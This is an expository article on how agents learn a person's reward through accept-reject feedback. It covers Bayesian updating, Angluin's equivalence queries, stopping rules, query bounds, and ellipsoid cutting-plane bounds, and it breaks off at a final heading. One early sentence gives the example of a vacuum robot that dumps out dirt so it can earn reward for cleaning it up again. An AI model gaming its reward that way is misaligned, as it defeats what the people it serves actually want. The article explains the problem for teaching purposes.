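# Accept-reject loops and stopping rules in reward learning from human feedback

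## How an accept-reject loop works

An accept-reject loop is a way for a machine, or agent, to find out what a person wants from it. The agent guesses the person's goal and shows the person something that follows from the guess, which the person accepts or rejects. After a rejection, the agent revises its guess and tries again, and at some point it stops asking. Researchers in learning theory, robotics, preference elicitation (the study of how to question people about what they value) and language-model training have built versions of this loop, mostly under other names, and no standard algorithm covers them all. The versions differ mainly in how the agent uses a rejection and what makes it stop.

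### Rewards, policies and trajectories

The goal usually takes the form of a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for better results. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A trajectory is the ordered record of the situations the agent met and the actions it took in one run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return of a trajectory as the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

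Lambert (2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The target is 70°F, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A sensible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off above it. One night's temperatures and on/off decisions make up a trajectory.

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but a reward for a household robot or a car in city traffic is much harder, and a plausible attempt can go badly wrong. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations instead, but someone must be able to demonstrate the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) sought a method for tasks where people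 can only recognise the behaviour they want. With about an hour of human feedback, they trained agents in new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward function.

All of this assumes that the person has a reward function to find. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, caution that none may exist where the judgement is subjective and possibly inconsistent, as in matters of taste. The loop can still run in such cases, but a proof that the agent will find the person's reward function is a weaker guarantee than it appears.

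### Propose, judge, revise, stop

The agent starts with a reward hypothesis, its current guess at the reward function the person has in mind. A round then goes as follows:

1. The agent makes a proposal, which can be a reward function, a policy, a trajectory or a description in words.
2. The person judges it. A "no" with no correction, comparison or explanation attached is a bare rejection.
3. The agent revises its hypothesis in light of the answer.
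4. The agent or the person decides whether to go another round.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a simple accept-reject loop in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent faces a series of tasks and proposes a policy for each. The person accepts the policy if it falls short of the best one by less than a threshold ε. Otherwise the person counts a mistake and shows the agent the best behaviour. The person never has to say how large the shortfall was. For this protocol, they prove a mistake bound, which is a maximum number of rejections.

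In language-model training, the person more often compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The rejected answer may still be decent, since the person judged it only against the other answer.

Designers also have to choose what to show. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) observe in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people often find it hard to inspect a policy or a learned reward function and tell whether it matches what they meant. Short clips of behaviour are easier to judge. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer on average. But a clip shows only a few situations, and approval of the clip applies only to those.

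After a rejection the agent has four main options, and a design can combine them:

- Return to the last accepted state, meaning the most recent hypothesis or policy the person approved. The agent gives up everything it has changed since.
- Delete the rejected candidate and pick another. This suits a short list and a person who makes no mistakes, since a single slip removes the right answer for good.
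- Keep the rejected proposal as a negative example, that is, as data that shapes later proposals.
- Ask for a correction. Each round then costs the person more effort and gives the agent more to work with.

The simplest stopping rule is an iteration limit, a maximum number of rounds or questions that the designer sets before the loop starts. The generic algorithm in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues stops after N rounds. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers in their simulated robotics experiments. An iteration limit limits the demand on the person's time, but reaching it is not evidence that the agent has learned enough.

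A patience rule stops the loop after k consecutive rounds without a specified change, such as an accepted proposal or a better score. As a baseline, Trinh and colleagues adapted a patience rule from supervised learning, under which the robot stops asking for demonstrations once its policy has stayed the same over a set number of them. Their own method uses a confidence bound on regret, which is how much worse the robot's choice is than the best choice under the person's true reward. The robot stops when, given the data, it is at least α-confident that its regret is at most ε. The person or designer sets α and ε.

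Cost can also be a reason to stop. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) compares each question's cost, such as the time it takes to answer, with its information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. The robot stops when every available question's cost exceeds its information gain.

The person can also declare the loop finished. Trinh and colleagues prefer not to depend on this, and count it as a benefit of their method that nobody has to predict when the robot has enough data. The case for relying on the user's word is stronger when the exchange changes what the user thinks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes such a system, in which language models help users clarify their preferences through dialogue and translate those preferences into reward functions. While the preferences are still forming,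 the agent has no fixed target against which to measure its uncertainty.

### Bayes' rule and the noisy choice

An agent that deletes candidates treats every answer as certain. The alternative is to hold a probability for each hypothesis and shift it with each answer. The resulting distribution over reward hypotheses, given all answers so far, is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(r | answer) = P(answer | r) × P(r) / Σ [ P(answer | r′) × P(r′) ]

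P(r) is the probability of hypothesis r before the answer, and P(answer | r) is the chance that a person whose reward is r would give that answer. Dividing by the sum over all hypotheses r′ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To use the rule, the agent needs a model of how people answer. The common one is the logistic model, also called Bradley-Terry after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. For a person with reward r who chooses between A and B,

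P(A over B | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. As β grows, errors disappear and each answer turns into a hard constraint on the reward, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show. With β = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when the two differ by 1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities where they were.

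When a person rejects a behavior without showing an alternative, the agent must infer what the behavior was compared to. Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as the person choosing the trajectory they expected over the one the robot produced, because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. The agent may never observe the expected trajectory, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong update.

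The logistic model also assumes that people almost never err on obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated human accuracy, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers are correct, so the error rate in their model never drops below 5%, however large the difference.

### One rejection worked by hand

For example, suppose a robot with dirty wheels has to cross a room with a rug in the middle, a setting close to one that Jeon and colleagues use for illustration. The robot has three hypotheses about the person's reward. Under "speed", only a quick arrival counts. The other two also value a quick arrival, but under "rug" driving on the rug is bad in itself, while under "dirt" only soiling it is bad. The robot starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for "speed", "rug" and "dirt", and proposes the straight line across the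 rug, which is best under "speed".

The person says no. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the proposal. Someone who cares only about speed would then say no by mistake with probability 0.1, and someone who minds the rug or the dirt would say no with probability 0.9.

| Reward hypothesis | Before | Chance of a "no" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
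| Rug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Dirt | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. "Speed" has gone from the most probable option to the least, but its probability is still above zero, so later answers can raise it again if the "no" was a mistake. Deleting "speed" outright would have left probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio of "rug" to "dirt" is still three to two because both make the rejection equally likely.

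The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the robot had assumed a 30% error rate, "speed" would have kept a probability of 0.30, with "rug" at 0.42 and "dirt" at 0.28. At 50%, the answer would not have changed the probabilities at all. Updating on several answers in turn also assumes that the errors are conditionally independent given the reward. A person who has misunderstood the proposal may well make the same mistake twice, and the robot's estimates would then be overconfident.

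The sum takes a minute with three hypotheses, but it is often intractable with continuous reward weights or a neural network. Trinh and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior. The standard method for language models, as Lambert describes it, instead fits the single reward model that makes the recorded choices most likely. An agent with only this best fit has no posterior to use when deciding whether to stop.

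### Behaving well without identifying the reward

After the rejection, the robot cannot tell which of the hypotheses "rug" and "dirt" is correct, but it does not need to for this room. As long as its wheels are dirty, the best route under both hypotheses goes around the rug, and their combined probability is 0.9. The robot can therefore be 90% sure that taking the detour causes no regret. That is enough to stop the loop after one question if the designer wants 90% confidence, but not if the designer wants 95%.

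Trinh and colleagues measure regret as the gap in expected return, under the person's true reward, between the best policy and the robot's policy. They normalise it by dividing by the gap between the best policy and a policy that acts at random. If the best policy earns 100, random action earns 20 and the robot earns 92, the regret is 8 and the normalised regret is 8/80, or 10%. Normalising matters because reward has no natural unit, so multiplying every reward by a thousand would multiply the raw regret by a thousand without changing the behaviour. The robot can't compute its actual regret because it doesn't know the true reward, so it computes what its regret would be under each hypothesis in the posterior and bases its confidence bound on those figures.

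Different rewards often lead to the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. More data of the same kind does not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentifiable, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note. They look for a remedy in more varied data, such as demonstrations in sufficiently different environments.

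Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward go unnoticed. Multiplying it by a positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s) and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Each step pays for the state the agent enters and charges for the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory the payments and charges cancel, except for the charge on the starting state, and no policy can alter that. The two rewards may look nothing alike on paper and still have the same optimal policies.

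Skalse and colleagues call such ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. By this test, most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the person gave the feedback. Comparisons without errors are an exception because they show only the order of the options. To choose between a sure middling result and an even gamble on the best and the worst, an agent has to know how far apart the three are. Comparisons with logistic noise do provide that information, because people err more often when two options are close, but only with unlimited data and that exact form of noise. The person in the rug example errs 10% of the time on every question, so those errors carry no information about how bad a proposal was.

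Problems arise when the environment changes. Once the robot's wheels have been washed, "dirt" favours the straight line, while "rug" still favours the detour. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger version for a broad class of data sources. They show that a reward can fit everything in the training environment and still be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the same actions. The result relies on letting the reward depend on the state that follows an action.

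Amin and colleagues set a stricter standard for this reason. They count two rewards as equivalent only if they give the same optimal policies in every possible task, where each task adds a known reward to the person's. Under that standard, the rewards may differ only by a constant. Even doubling the person's reward would change its weight relative to the task's reward. When the agent may choose the tasks, it can find the reward to within ε by a kind of binary search, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with log(1/ε). This number is the method's query complexity, meaning how many questions it must ask the person to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. When the agent can't choose the tasks, no such guarantee is possible in general. If the same task came up every day, the agent might never identify the reward, but it could avoid further mistakes by copying the first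 demonstration.

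## What a bare rejection can teach

A single "no" changed the robot's beliefs a lot in the rug example, where it had only three hypotheses, but the same answer may change almost nothing when there are a thousand. How much the agent learns also depends on what it proposed and on what the person adds to the refusal. Learning theorists have been quantifying both effects since the 1980s.

### Equivalence queries

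*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner that has to find an unknown set, which could be the set of all behaviours a person would approve of. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a set and a teacher accepts or rejects it. With each rejection, the teacher supplies a counterexample, an item that belongs to either the proposed set or the correct one but not both. The paper also defines a restricted version in which the teacher says only yes or no, so a "no" is a bare rejection.

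Angluin gives an example from poker. A learner trying to work out when one hand beats another proposes that the first hand wins whenever it holds two or three cards of equal value. The teacher says no and points to a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. The twos fit the proposed rule but lose, so the learner can see that the value of the pair matters. After a bare "no", the learner would know only that the rule is wrong for at least one matchup, and possibly for most.

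### 1,023 rejections or ten

Suppose a household robot has to learn which of ten rooms it may enter. Each room is either open or closed to it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. If the robot proposes a complete list and the person gives a bare "no", that rules out one list and leaves 1,023. In the worst case, the robot gets 1,023 rejections before only the right list remains. If all the lists are equally probable, it gets about 512 on average. Identifying the list takes ten bits of information. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers yields one bit, while proposing one list out of 1,024 yields about 0.011 bits on average.

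Now suppose the person names a room that the list gets wrong, such as the kitchen. The robot can then drop the half of all possible lists that make the same mistake. The first rejection leaves 512 lists, the second leaves 256, and the robot needs at most ten rejections to find the right list.

The same saving is available for any finite list of hypotheses if the learner proposes, for each item, the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give. This strategy is often called halving. A counterexample shows that the majority was wrong about some item, which eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. Angluin shows that halving needs at most log₂ N queries, rounded down, for N hypotheses, while going through them one by one can take N − 1.

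The vote may produce a proposal that is not on the list, and the saving can depend on letting the learner make it. For example, suppose exactly one of 1,024 floor positions is acceptable for a charging station, and each hypothesis corresponds to a different position. Any given position is unacceptable under all but one hypothesis, so the majority vote proposes that no position is acceptable. The only possible counterexample is the right position, so the learner finishes after one rejection. A learner that has to name a position can do much worse, because the teacher can reject each proposal by pointing to the position just named, which eliminates only one hypothesis. Angluin proves that such a learner needs 1,023 queries in the worst case, even if it may also ask about individual positions.

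With the ten rooms, the agent can settle the list by asking ten separate questions, one per room, even if it gets only bare answers. A bare rejection is therefore most useful when the proposal is right under half of the remaining hypotheses, and a designer who expects bare rejections should have the agent propose small pieces of behaviour where the task allows it. The charging station task doesn't allow it, because each position is right under only one hypothesis.

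A majority vote among hypotheses can produce a proposal that makes no sense. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give the example of learning how a person ranks several options. The learner lets all the rankings that fit the evidence vote on each pair. Three rankings can produce a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, which is not a ranking, and a user would reject it as nonsense. Keeping a list of hypotheses to poll is also impractical in most domains. Angluin found a way to avoid this for rules that require several conditions to hold at once, where each condition is an either-or of at most k features. The learner starts with every possible condition and strikes out those that a counterexample violates. With ten features and k = 2 there are at most 441 conditions, so at most 441 rejections, although there are far too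 many possible rules to list. For rewards with continuous weights, the ellipsoid method shrinks a volume of candidates in a similar way.

### How the person picks the counterexample

The worst case with the charging station occurs only if the teacher always gives the least useful counterexample, which people have no reason to do. Braverman and colleagues return to Angluin's model with deployed systems in mind, such as a language model whose developer revises it after users flag bad responses, and assume a less hostile teacher. If the robot names position 17 and the right one is position 400, the two hypotheses differ only on those two positions. A teacher who picks one of them at random reveals the answer half the time, so the learner needs about two rejections on average, however many positions there are.

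Their general result covers every teacher whose choice of counterexample would stay the same if the learner's hypothesis and the correct one were swapped. They call such teachers symmetric. A teacher that picks a random error is symmetric, and so is one that checks the cases in a fixed order and reports the first error. The proof uses the fact that, on any item where the proposal and the truth disagree, the remaining hypotheses that agree with the proposal and those that agree with the truth cannot both be a majority. By choosing its proposals at random from the list of remaining hypotheses, with suitable probabilities, the learner can give each rejection at least an even chance of halving the list. With 1,024 hypotheses, this takes at most 20 rejections on average.

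The number of hypotheses often overstates the difficulty. Braverman and colleagues obtain a tighter result using the Littlestone dimension, d, which is the depth of the deepest tree of two-answer questions in which every path of answers fits some hypothesis. It is ten for the rooms and one for the charging station, although both have 1,024 hypotheses. Against symmetric teachers, the expected number of queries grows in proportion to d, and some symmetric teachers force every learner to use that many. The result assumes a finite list of hypotheses and a learner that knows how the teacher picks counterexamples, which is a demanding assumption when the teacher is a real user.

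Users often flag a response as wrong without supplying a better one. When only two answers are possible, rejecting one identifies the other. When there are k possible answers, k − 1 remain, and Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to d × k × log k. For some classes of hypotheses, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With a hundred possible answers, the factor k × log k is several hundred. Unless the hypotheses narrow the choice, this is a serious problem for open-ended text, where almost any string of words could be the right response.

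### Accepting after a run of passed checks

All of this assumes a teacher who can tell whether an entire hypothesis is correct. Angluin doubted that a human expert could do this reliably, and Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, consider it almost always infeasible in practice. Angluin's substitute is a series of random checks. The learner draws cases at random, asks the expert about each and compares the answer with its own. A mismatch serves as a counterexample, and the learner revises its hypothesis. If the i-th hypothesis passes

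q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

checks in a row, rounded up, the learner accepts it and stops. Here ε is the error rate that the designer will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated chance of ending up with a worse one.

With ε = δ = 0.05, the first hypothesis must pass 74 checks and the second 88. Each further hypothesis adds about 14, so the tenth needs 199. The number rises because every new proposal is another chance for a bad hypothesis to pass by luck. A hypothesis that is wrong in 5% of cases passes 74 random checks with probability 0.95⁷⁴, or about 2.2%. If the learner always used 74 checks and tried ten such hypotheses, the chance of accepting one of them would be about 20%. Angluin's formula instead allows a risk of δ/2 for the first hypothesis, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on. These risks add up to no more than δ, however many proposals the learner makes.

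The learner is guaranteed, with probability at least 95%, not to stop on a hypothesis that is wrong in more than 5% of cases. This guarantee applies only to cases from the same source as the checks, so it does not carry over if a designer draws the checks from one house and then sends the robot to another. The 5% measures only how often errors occur, so a rare, disastrous mistake counts for less than a common, trivial one. The accepted hypothesis may well be imperfect, since one that is wrong in 1% of cases passes 74 checks nearly half the time.

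Accepting a small error rate can make the search much shorter. For the charging station, Angluin shows that the number of random labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. Either the right position turns up among the examples, or it is so rare in the source that missing it hardly affects the error rate. Checking the proposals can still take many answers from the expert. A learner that repeatedly halves a set of 1,024 hypotheses makes at most ten proposals, but checking all ten could take up to 1,366 answers.

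This is a patience rule that stops after a run of passed checks, rather than the more common run of failed attempts to improve the hypothesis. Unlike failed attempts, passed checks are evidence that the hypothesis is good. The rule can run forever if the learner cannot express the person's true criterion, because every hypothesis may eventually fail a check. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) adds an iteration limit to prevent this, but a learner that stops at the limit has no guarantee.

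The expert's own errors are a bigger problem. Suppose the learner has found the right hypothesis, but the expert gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance of 74 matching answers in a row is then about 0.04%, so the learner will almost certainly reject the right hypothesis.

### Yes-or-no answers with errors

In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, Kong and Yang (2023) prove a bound on the number of questions when the answers contain errors. Their agent first explores its environment without a reward and records the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. It then picks some of these records and asks a person whether each action was good or bad, so each question is a proposal that the person accepts or rejects. The agent learns a reward function from the answers and uses it to plan a policy. Because the exploration does not depend on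 the reward, the same records can be used for several tasks.

Kong and Yang model the person's answers with f(z), the probability that the person answers "good" for record z. They define an action as truly good if this probability is above one half. f(z) always differs from one half by at least Δ, the noise margin, so an expert who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3. Defining a good action by the person's usual answer leaves no room for systematic mistakes. If a person usually calls a bad action good, the action counts as good, and the agent will learn to take it.

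The agent considers pairs of response models that nearly agree on all the records chosen so far, and next asks about the record on which such a pair can differ the most. After N questions, no such pair can differ by more than Δ/2 on any record in the pool. The agent then fits a model to the answers by least squares and rounds each prediction to "good" or "bad". With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted model is close enough to the true one, relative to the margin, that every prediction falls on the correct side of one half and every label in the pool is correct.

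The number of questions is

N = C × (D² + D × ln(1/δ)) × (ln D)² / Δ²

where C is a constant and D measures how complex the possible response models are. One ingredient of D is the eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of questions in which each answer could still come as a surprise to an agent that knows all the earlier answers. For linear models, D grows in proportion to the number of features. The division by Δ² is the price of noise, since telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one takes many tosses. An expert who is right only 55% of the time has a margin of 0.05 and needs 36 times as many questions as one who is right 80% of the time.

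The number of questions does not depend on how good the final policy has to be or on how complicated the environment is, so more exploration can improve the policy without asking the person more questions. This is true only if the margin condition holds. Kong and Yang also analyse a setting in which a few records are close calls, where the bound on the number of questions increases with the required accuracy.

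The search for disagreement uses only the records already chosen and ignores the person's answers. The agent can therefore choose all N questions in advance and ask them in one batch. N is an iteration limit that the designer computes beforehand, and it has a guarantee that an arbitrary limit lacks. But the agent can't stop early if the answers turn out to be clear.

The calculation also needs the margin, which designers rarely know. Kong and Yang suggest starting with a guess of one half and running the whole procedure. If some fitted predictions are too close to one half, the agent halves the guess and runs it again. The number of batches then depends on the answers, but grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ. As in Angluin's rule, each new attempt gets a smaller share of the total risk.

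Kong and Yang tested the method in a small simulated world with 20 states and two decisions per run. The response model had five features, the margin was 0.05 and a program supplied the noisy answers. The agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the best possible return, while an agent that picked its questions at random from the same recordings needed about 200. The margin mattered as much as the choice of questions. With 100 questions, the average error fell from 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

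These numbers are far from what the formula would prescribe. Kong and Yang do not specify the constant C, but if it were 1, then D = 5, Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 would give about 41,000 questions for each of the two decisions. The formula covers every label in the pool, while the simulation measured average performance. Still, asking that many questions would exhaust any human teacher. The formula is more useful for predicting how the number of questions changes when the person becomes less reliable or the reward more complex. The simulation is evidence for choosing questions actively, but it used artificial answers whose errors were independent, as the theory requires.

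### Rejections that come with reasons

People who reject something often say why, and a reason can teach as much as many bare rejections. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how many. In its model, the agent acts and receives feedback in words but does not see the reward. A hypothesis is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the reward and the feedback. The agent has a verifier, a function that scores how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a piece of feedback. A score of zero means the feedback does not contradict the hypothesis, though the hypothesis may still be false.

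Suppose an agent bets on coin tosses and thinks the coin may be fair or may always land tails. It bets on heads and is told that the bet matched the toss. The verifier then rules out the always-tails hypothesis. If the bet had missed, both hypotheses would have survived. The agent would have learned more from a comment that the coin seems to favour tails than from the miss alone.

Xu and colleagues adapt the eluder dimension to measure how much feedback helps. Their version, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still in doubt after feedback on all the earlier ones. The reward is in doubt if two hypotheses both fit that feedback but predict clearly different rewards for the action. The dimension is small when a little feedback reveals a lot about the reward, and infinite when the feedback is random text.

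Their main example is a solution with L steps, each chosen from s options, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With four options and five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 solutions, the same as the number of lists of rooms. The table shows how the dimension grows for four kinds of feedback, and the most rejections a systematic agent would need in this case.

| Feedback after a wrong solution | Growth of the dimension | Most rejections with s = 4, L = 5 |
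|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong | s^L | 1,023 |
| Position of the first wrong step | s × L | 15 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 |

The exponential saving comes from knowing where the first error is. Once the agent knows that the first two steps are right, it can keep them and work on the third, so it solves five problems with four options each instead of one problem with 1,024. If the person also corrects the wrong step, this saves only a further factor of s. These figures fit those of Braverman and colleagues, in whose terms a person who reports the first error is a symmetric teacher. The Littlestone dimension here is L, and their bound is proportional to L when the person also corrects the error and to L × s × log s when the person only points to it.

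The gap is this wide because a bare accept or reject gives no credit for a partly correct solution. If the person reported how many steps were right, as in the game Mastermind, that number alone would help the agent a lot. Explanations exponentially reduce the number of attempts needed when success requires many parts to be right together and the explanation lets the agent work out each part separately. In a task with a single part, such as the charging station, an explanation that only repeats the location the robot just named adds nothing.

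Sometimes nobody has to work to locate the error. When a program rejects an input, its error message often shows whether the input was incomplete or whether no continuation could have made it valid. Fernando and colleagues built a learner that uses this information to work out which inputs a program accepts. They prove that it asks fewer questions than Angluin's standard algorithm whenever the format has some inputs that no continuation could make valid, as most practical formats do. A person, by contrast, has to find and describe the error, so the benefit of fewer rounds has to be weighed against a longer answer in each one.

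Xu and colleagues also prove that feedback in words is never harder to learn from than the reward itself, by their measure, as long as the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Feedback that fails this condition can still be excellent. If a person names only the best action, the agent knows what to do but learns nothing about the rewards of the other actions. Their measure, the transfer eluder dimension, can then be infinite, so a large value does not prove that a problem is hard.

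Their algorithm, HELiX, handles this case with a check for consensus. In each round it does the following:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average conflict with all the feedback so far is close to the lowest.
2. It looks for an action that is best under every hypothesis it has kept. If there is one, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it. Either the reward is as high as promised or the feedback should help to rule the hypothesis out.

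The consensus check resembles the choice of the detour in the rug example, but it is stricter, because HELiX keeps exploring if even one surviving hypothesis ranks another action higher. Once there is consensus and the true hypothesis has survived, regret is zero in every later round.

HELiX's total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, leaving aside terms for the size of the hypothesis space and logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks slowly. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the verifier's score is a squared error. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates and that, on average, it fits the feedback it generates at least as well as any other hypothesis.

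No agent can search all possible texts, so the practical version uses a language model for each step. The model writes several hypotheses that fit the feedback so far and proposes the best action for each. It then scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action scores highest under all of them, the agent takes that consensus action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest single score. Xu and colleagues tested this method on Battleship and Minesweeper with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The method collected more reward than the same model reasoning toward one action at a time, by a large margin in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most. It also did better than a version without the consensus check.

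The games supplied the feedback, so the experiments did not test how well the method works with vague or mistaken human explanations. The regret bound also does not cover the practical version, which relies on the language model to write varied hypotheses that fit the history and to score actions fairly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current models may do neither reliably. If all the sampled hypotheses share a mistake, the agent will find a consensus and stop exploring too early.

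## Rejection followed by a demonstration or correction

A person who rejects a proposal can show the agent a better one instead of explaining what is wrong. A demonstration shows the best behaviour for the task, while a correction only has to improve on what the agent proposed. Either way, the agent learns that the person prefers the new behaviour to its proposal. These comparisons are enough to limit how often, or how badly, the agent can go wrong, even when the reward has continuous weights and the agent can't list its hypotheses.

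### From a rejection to a cut

In Amin and colleagues' repeated inverse reinforcement learning, each task adds a known reward to the person's hidden reward, which never changes. For example, a self-driving car may earn the task reward for parking, while the person also cares about courtesy to other drivers. If the car parks perfectly but boxes in its neighbour, the person rejects its behaviour.

Each policy has d features, such as the share of time the agent spends in a certain room. The person's reward gives each feature a hidden weight between −1 and 1. A policy's value is its task reward plus the weighted sum of its features. Amin and colleagues scale the features so that their absolute values add up to at most 1.

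The agent keeps track of the plausible weights with an ellipsoid, which is a stretched ball (an ellipse if there are two features). Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its reward hypothesis and proposes the best policy under it.
2. If the policy's loss is at most ε, the person accepts and the ellipsoid stays the same.
3. Otherwise the person rejects the policy and demonstrates the best one. The agent cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and keeps the half that fits the demonstration.
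4. The agent encloses that half in the smallest ellipsoid that can contain it. The centre of the new ellipsoid is the next hypothesis.

The cut follows from two facts. Under the true weights θ*, the demonstration beats the proposal by more than ε. Under the centre c, the proposal is at least as good as the demonstration, because the agent chose it as the best policy under c. Subtracting one from the other cancels the task reward and leaves

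(θ* − c) · (x* − x) > ε

where x* and x are the features of the demonstration and the proposal, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The agent can therefore discard every θ for which the left side would be negative.

Suppose a robot has to cross a flat, and the two features are the shares of the trip spent on a rug and in the kitchen. The person's hidden weights are −0.8 for the rug and −0.1 for the kitchen. The robot's first ellipse is a circle around (0, 0), so it considers only the task reward. The direct route has a task reward of 0.3 and spends 60% of the trip on the rug, while a detour has a task reward of 0.1 and spends 20% of the trip in the kitchen. The robot proposes the direct route. To the person, that route is worth 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18, and the detour is worth 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08. The loss of 0.26 exceeds the tolerance ε = 0.1, so the person rejects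 the proposal and demonstrates the detour.

After the cut, the new centre is at about −0.45 for the rug and 0.15 for the kitchen. Under these weights the detour scores 0.13 and the direct route 0.03, so the robot would now get this task right. Its estimate for the rug has improved, but the one for the kitchen has got worse and now has the wrong sign. This happened because the preferred route went through the kitchen, so the update raised the kitchen's weight too.

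### Why the rejections run out

Each rejection shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), a standard result about ellipsoids. With five features (d = 5), the ellipsoid loses at least 8% of its volume each time.

The volume can't shrink forever, because the cuts never remove weights that are very close to the true ones. If a cut removes θ, then (θ − c) · (x* − x) is negative, while the same expression for θ* is greater than ε. So (θ* − θ) · (x* − x) is also greater than ε. The entries of x* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so θ and θ* must differ by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. Everything closer than that survives. Even if θ* is at a corner of the range of possible weights, the surviving region contains a ball of radius ε/4. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so

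number of rejections ≤ 2(d+1) × d × ln(√d ÷ (ε/4)) = 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε)

With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 270 rejections over the agent's lifetime, regardless of how many tasks it faces or who chooses them. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 138 rejections, while doubling the number of features with ε still at 0.1 raises the bound to about 1,065. The number of features matters most when the reward assigns each state its own value, because d is then the number of states minus one. With 100 states, the bound is about 119,000.

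Amin and colleagues also prove that any agent makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their construction, each task depends on a single feature, and an adversary sets the task reward so that either action is equally likely to be right. The agent errs about half the time, and each answer roughly halves the range of possible values for that feature's weight. The range can be halved about log₂(1/ε) times for each of the d features. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the proof guarantees only two or three mistakes on average, far below 270.

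Much of this gap comes from enclosing the remaining half in a new ellipsoid. In the robot example, the cut removes half of the circle, but the new ellipse still has 77% of the circle's area. An agent could instead keep the exact region that remains and act on its centre of gravity. Every cut would then remove at least 37% of the volume, by a theorem of Grünbaum's. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) applies this theorem to a related problem. With the rest of the proof unchanged, the bound falls to about 2.2 × d × ln(4/ε), which is the same order as the lower bound and gives 40 rejections in the example. But the agent would have to store every cut and find the centre of an increasingly complicated shape, whereas an ellipsoid takes only a centre and a d × d matrix to describe, however many rejections there have been.

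### Why acceptance changes nothing

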